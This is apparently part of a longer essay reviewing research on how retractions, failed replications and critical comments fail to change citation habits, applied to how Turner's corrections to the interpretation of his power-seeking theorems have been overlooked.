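Thorstad seems to have missed most of what Turner had said about the theorems, and this is normal in science. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics have found that later authors usually take no notice when somebody withdraws, criticises or fails to reproduce a published result.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make, since it withdraws the whole paper. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined the passages in which other articles cited 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, a large index of medical research. Of the 13,252 passages in articles published after the year of the retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

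Citations often fall after a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider mention an earlier study in which 240 of 250 retracted papers received fewer citations after the retraction than in an equally long period before it. But most papers get fewer citations as they age, so the fall may have little to do with the retraction.

A preprint by Hugo Studd and colleagues dealt with this by using a comparison group. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, they followed 172 papers on clinical trials by a single nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23, attached some other warning to 79 and taken no action on 70. Citations rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a paper carried a warning. The warnings came five years after publication on average, when citations were usually already near their peak. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote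 the PubMed study, wasn't convinced that one researcher's papers are representative of others.

Many authors who cite a retracted paper don't know it was retracted. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre emailed such authors, and 80.6% of the 15,667 who answered a survey question had been unaware of the retraction. Retractions also get little publicity, far less than the retracted papers first received. Hao Peng, a co-author of a study described in Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022), said that retracted papers often get extra attention at first because their results tend to be flashy.

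The main exception is Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which The Lancet partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2% of the works citing the paper between 2005 and 2010 mentioned the partial retraction. Of those citing it from 2011 to 2018, 71.7% mentioned either the partial or the full retraction. So authors can learn to cite a discredited paper properly, but in this case it took years and a major public scandal.

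### Failed replications and published criticism

A failed replication is a closer comparison, because the original paper stays in the literature and readers have to decide for themselves how far to trust it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers whose experiments three large projects had repeated. Papers whose results failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those whose results replicated. The gap didn't close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failure.

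Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, a magazine report on the study, misstated this finding. It said that other authors cited non-replicable papers "over 150 times more often", but the study found a difference of 153 citations, not a factor of 150.

Two studies used the same large psychology project and found that replications had little or no effect on citations of the original studies. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* covers 95 replications and reports little evidence that citations changed in response. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) covers 98 articles and estimates that failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication.

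Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate, a larger sample than in the earlier studies. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations, and estimated a drop from about 24 a year to 21, or 14%. The drop grew over time. The earlier studies may have been too small to detect such a modest effect, so this result doesn't really contradict them. But psychologists were becoming more suspicious of small experiments in general during those years, which could explain some of the decline.

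Counts like these don't distinguish praise from criticism. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues therefore read 604 articles that cited one of five well-known psychology experiments, and judged whether each article used the experiment to support a claim. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the originals. After a failed replication of a 1988 experiment on whether facial expressions affect emotions, the share of citations to it that were favourable fell from 88% to 78%, and the unfavourable share rose from 0% to 7%. For a 1998 experiment on whether using willpower depletes it, the favourable share fell only from 79% to 77%.

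A scientist can have good reasons to trust an original experiment over a replication, but one would expect an article to give them. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 articles that cited an original favourably while also citing its replication, and only about half of them offered any defence of the original.

Written criticism does no better. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that the American Economic Review published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other authors barely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had found substantive problems. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* reports much the same for critical letters. Most researchers who cite the letters work on similar topics, while those in more distant fields overlook them.

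The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) describes a study in which the original articles were cited 17 times more often than the rebuttals. Some authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the article it rebutted, and the researchers had to add an unplanned category for these cases.

### Authors who change their minds

Authors correct themselves in public much less often. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. They had made this public in only 17% of cases, mostly in a later publication, a talk or a social media post, with no direct link from the original paper. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about hurting their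 co-authors' feelings. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Turner is unusual by this standard because he has gone public repeatedly. He is fairly typical in where he did it.

Rohrer and colleagues also published statements by researchers about 13 findings they no longer trusted. Most described statistical mistakes or selective reporting, but four involved what the project calls invalid inference. For example, Tom Heyman had studied how reading one word speeds up recognition of a related one, and used different kinds of word pairs to distinguish between two explanations. He later realised that the pairs also differed in other ways. Invalid inference is the closest category to the power-seeking case because the error was in the conclusion drawn from the results.

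An author's admission of error may persuade people who hear about it. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 96 people to imagine a published finding that other researchers had contradicted in a low-ranked journal. On average, they put the chance that the finding was correct at 79%. When told that the original authors accepted the criticism, they lowered this to 42%. If the criticism had also appeared in the same journal as the finding, they lowered it to 16%.

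These numbers probably exaggerate the effect, because the finding was imaginary and everyone read the version without the admission first, which made the change obvious. Psychologists also disagree about how well corrections of scientific misinformation work in general. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended their analysis against more optimistic critics.

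### What carries over to the power-seeking theorems

Nearly all of this research is about results that were wrong or doubtful. The power-seeking theorems are true, so there is nothing to retract and no experiment to repeat. Turner and his co-authors corrected the interpretation that the theorems describe what trained AI systems will probably do.

People should stop relying on a fraudulent clinical trial, but a mathematician who extends the power-seeking theorems has good reason to cite them and may have no reason to mention trained agents. The correction matters for authors who cite the theorems as evidence about real systems. Studies that only count citations are therefore a poor guide to this case, because ten years of level citations to the 2021 paper wouldn't show whether the correction had failed. One would have to read the citing passages, as Hardwicke and colleagues did, and check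 whether each claim goes beyond optimal policies.

The findings about awareness apply better to the power-seeking theorems. Someone who read the 2021 paper when it came out has no particular reason to look it up again, and the same is true of a paper that was later retracted. Some citation software now warns users about retracted papers, but it can't warn them when an author rethinks what a theorem means, which makes the power-seeking corrections easier to miss. On the other hand, AI alignment is a small field, and many people in it know Turner's views. Five of the eight texts discussed earlier mention a correction, which is far more than 5% or 12%, but the sample is too small for a real comparison.

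The research on critical letters suggests that readers outside the field are the most likely to miss a correction. Thorstad, a philosopher, fits this pattern. Ngo and his co-authors' treatment of the sequel resembles the misreading of rebuttals, since they cite it only as an extension of the original result, despite the warning in the sequel's abstract.

The experiment's finding about authors' admissions applies only partly to Turner. Participants heard that the authors accepted their finding was invalid, whereas Turner stands by the theorems and rejects a use of them. Rohrer and colleagues argue that authors' doubts deserve weight partly because authors know things about their experiments that readers can't see. A theorem has no such hidden details, so the weight of Turner's verdict depends mainly on his arguments. Still, authors are usually biased in favour of their own work, so it carries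 some weight when one of them criticises it.

### Five ways to correct the scope of a result

Authors can try to prevent or correct an overly broad reading of a formal result in several ways, and Turner and his co-authors used most of them to some extent.

| Practice | Use for the power-seeking papers |
|---|---|
| State the scope in the title or abstract | Partly. The 2021 title has "optimal policies", but only the sequel's abstract warns about trained agents |
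| Include a paragraph on what the result does not show | Yes, in the paper's conclusion and near the end of Turner's forum post |
| Issue a new version with a visible notice | Yes, for the preprint and the forum posts, though the preprint's caveat about reward is in a footnote |
| Link a correction from the publisher's page | No |
| Write to people who use the work | Turner objected in comments to Krakovna and Kramar; a reader, not an author, raised the problem with Elstner's explainer |

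None of the studies above tested whether a careful title or abstract prevents misreading. The history of the theorems weakly suggests that a careful title helps. Later texts mostly kept the word "optimal", which is in the title, while Ngo and his co-authors left out the symmetry condition, which is in the abstract but not the title. But "optimal" is also much easier to explain than a symmetry between sets of outcomes, so the title may not be the reason.

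The same studies didn't test *a paragraph on what the result does not show* either. The main advantage of such a paragraph is that it is in the paper from the start, so it appears in every copy, including the conference version, which lacks Turner's later warnings. In the 2021 paper it came at the very end, but it would have done more good next to the theorem about shutdown.

*A new version with a notice* helps people who open it. The study of the nutrition researcher's papers gives little reason to expect more, since even formal warnings from journals made no clear difference to citations. One problem is that notices often get lost when people download references. In a comment on the Retraction Watch report, a reader described downloading the records of 47 retracted articles in bulk. The retractions showed up only in the article-type field, and the reader's citation software gave no alert.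 The comment on Turner's preprint could be missed just as easily.

The evidence on *a correction at the publisher* is better, but mixed. In another experiment by Eriksson and Simpson, 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science read about a real finding and a later study that contradicted it. Their confidence in the finding fell by 21 points if they were told that both had appeared in the same prestigious journal, but by only 9 points if the later study was in a lower-ranked one. Yet hardly anyone cited the comments in the American Economic Review, even though they appeared in the same journal as the papers they discussed. Publishing a correction in the same journal seems to make it more convincing, but doesn't ensure that people read it.

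Journals also seldom use correction notices to change an interpretation. Heyman and Maerten (2020), in *Correction notices in psychology*, examined 214 notices from three journals. Many dealt with details such as authors' names, affiliations or missing references. Of the 65 that changed any results, only three included a statement that the main conclusion had changed. A conference asked to post a notice about a paper with no errors would have few examples to follow. Rohrer and colleagues suggest that journals let authors add amendments that go beyond simple corrections. Such amendments would suit a case like this.

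Researchers have tested writing to people who use the work in two randomised trials, with disappointing results. DeVito and colleagues sent 246,749 emails about roughly half of nearly 16,000 retracted articles. Over the next year, those articles gathered new citations at about the same rate as the rest. The trial may have missed some of the benefit, because the emails went to people who had already cited an article, while the count included new citations by anyone.

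Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tried a more targeted approach in *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. For 86 medical reviews and guidelines that relied on retracted trials, they wrote to the authors and in some cases also the editors. Removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of about half of these publications. The team received replies about 44 of the 86, but only nine had been corrected a year later. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections.

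Online explainers and reading lists should be easier to fix than a published medical review, because whoever runs them can change a sentence without asking a journal. Rohrer and colleagues give an encouraging example. In January 2018, a German weekly newspaper cited a psychology finding that later work had already corrected. Someone alerted the journalist, who published a correction within a month.
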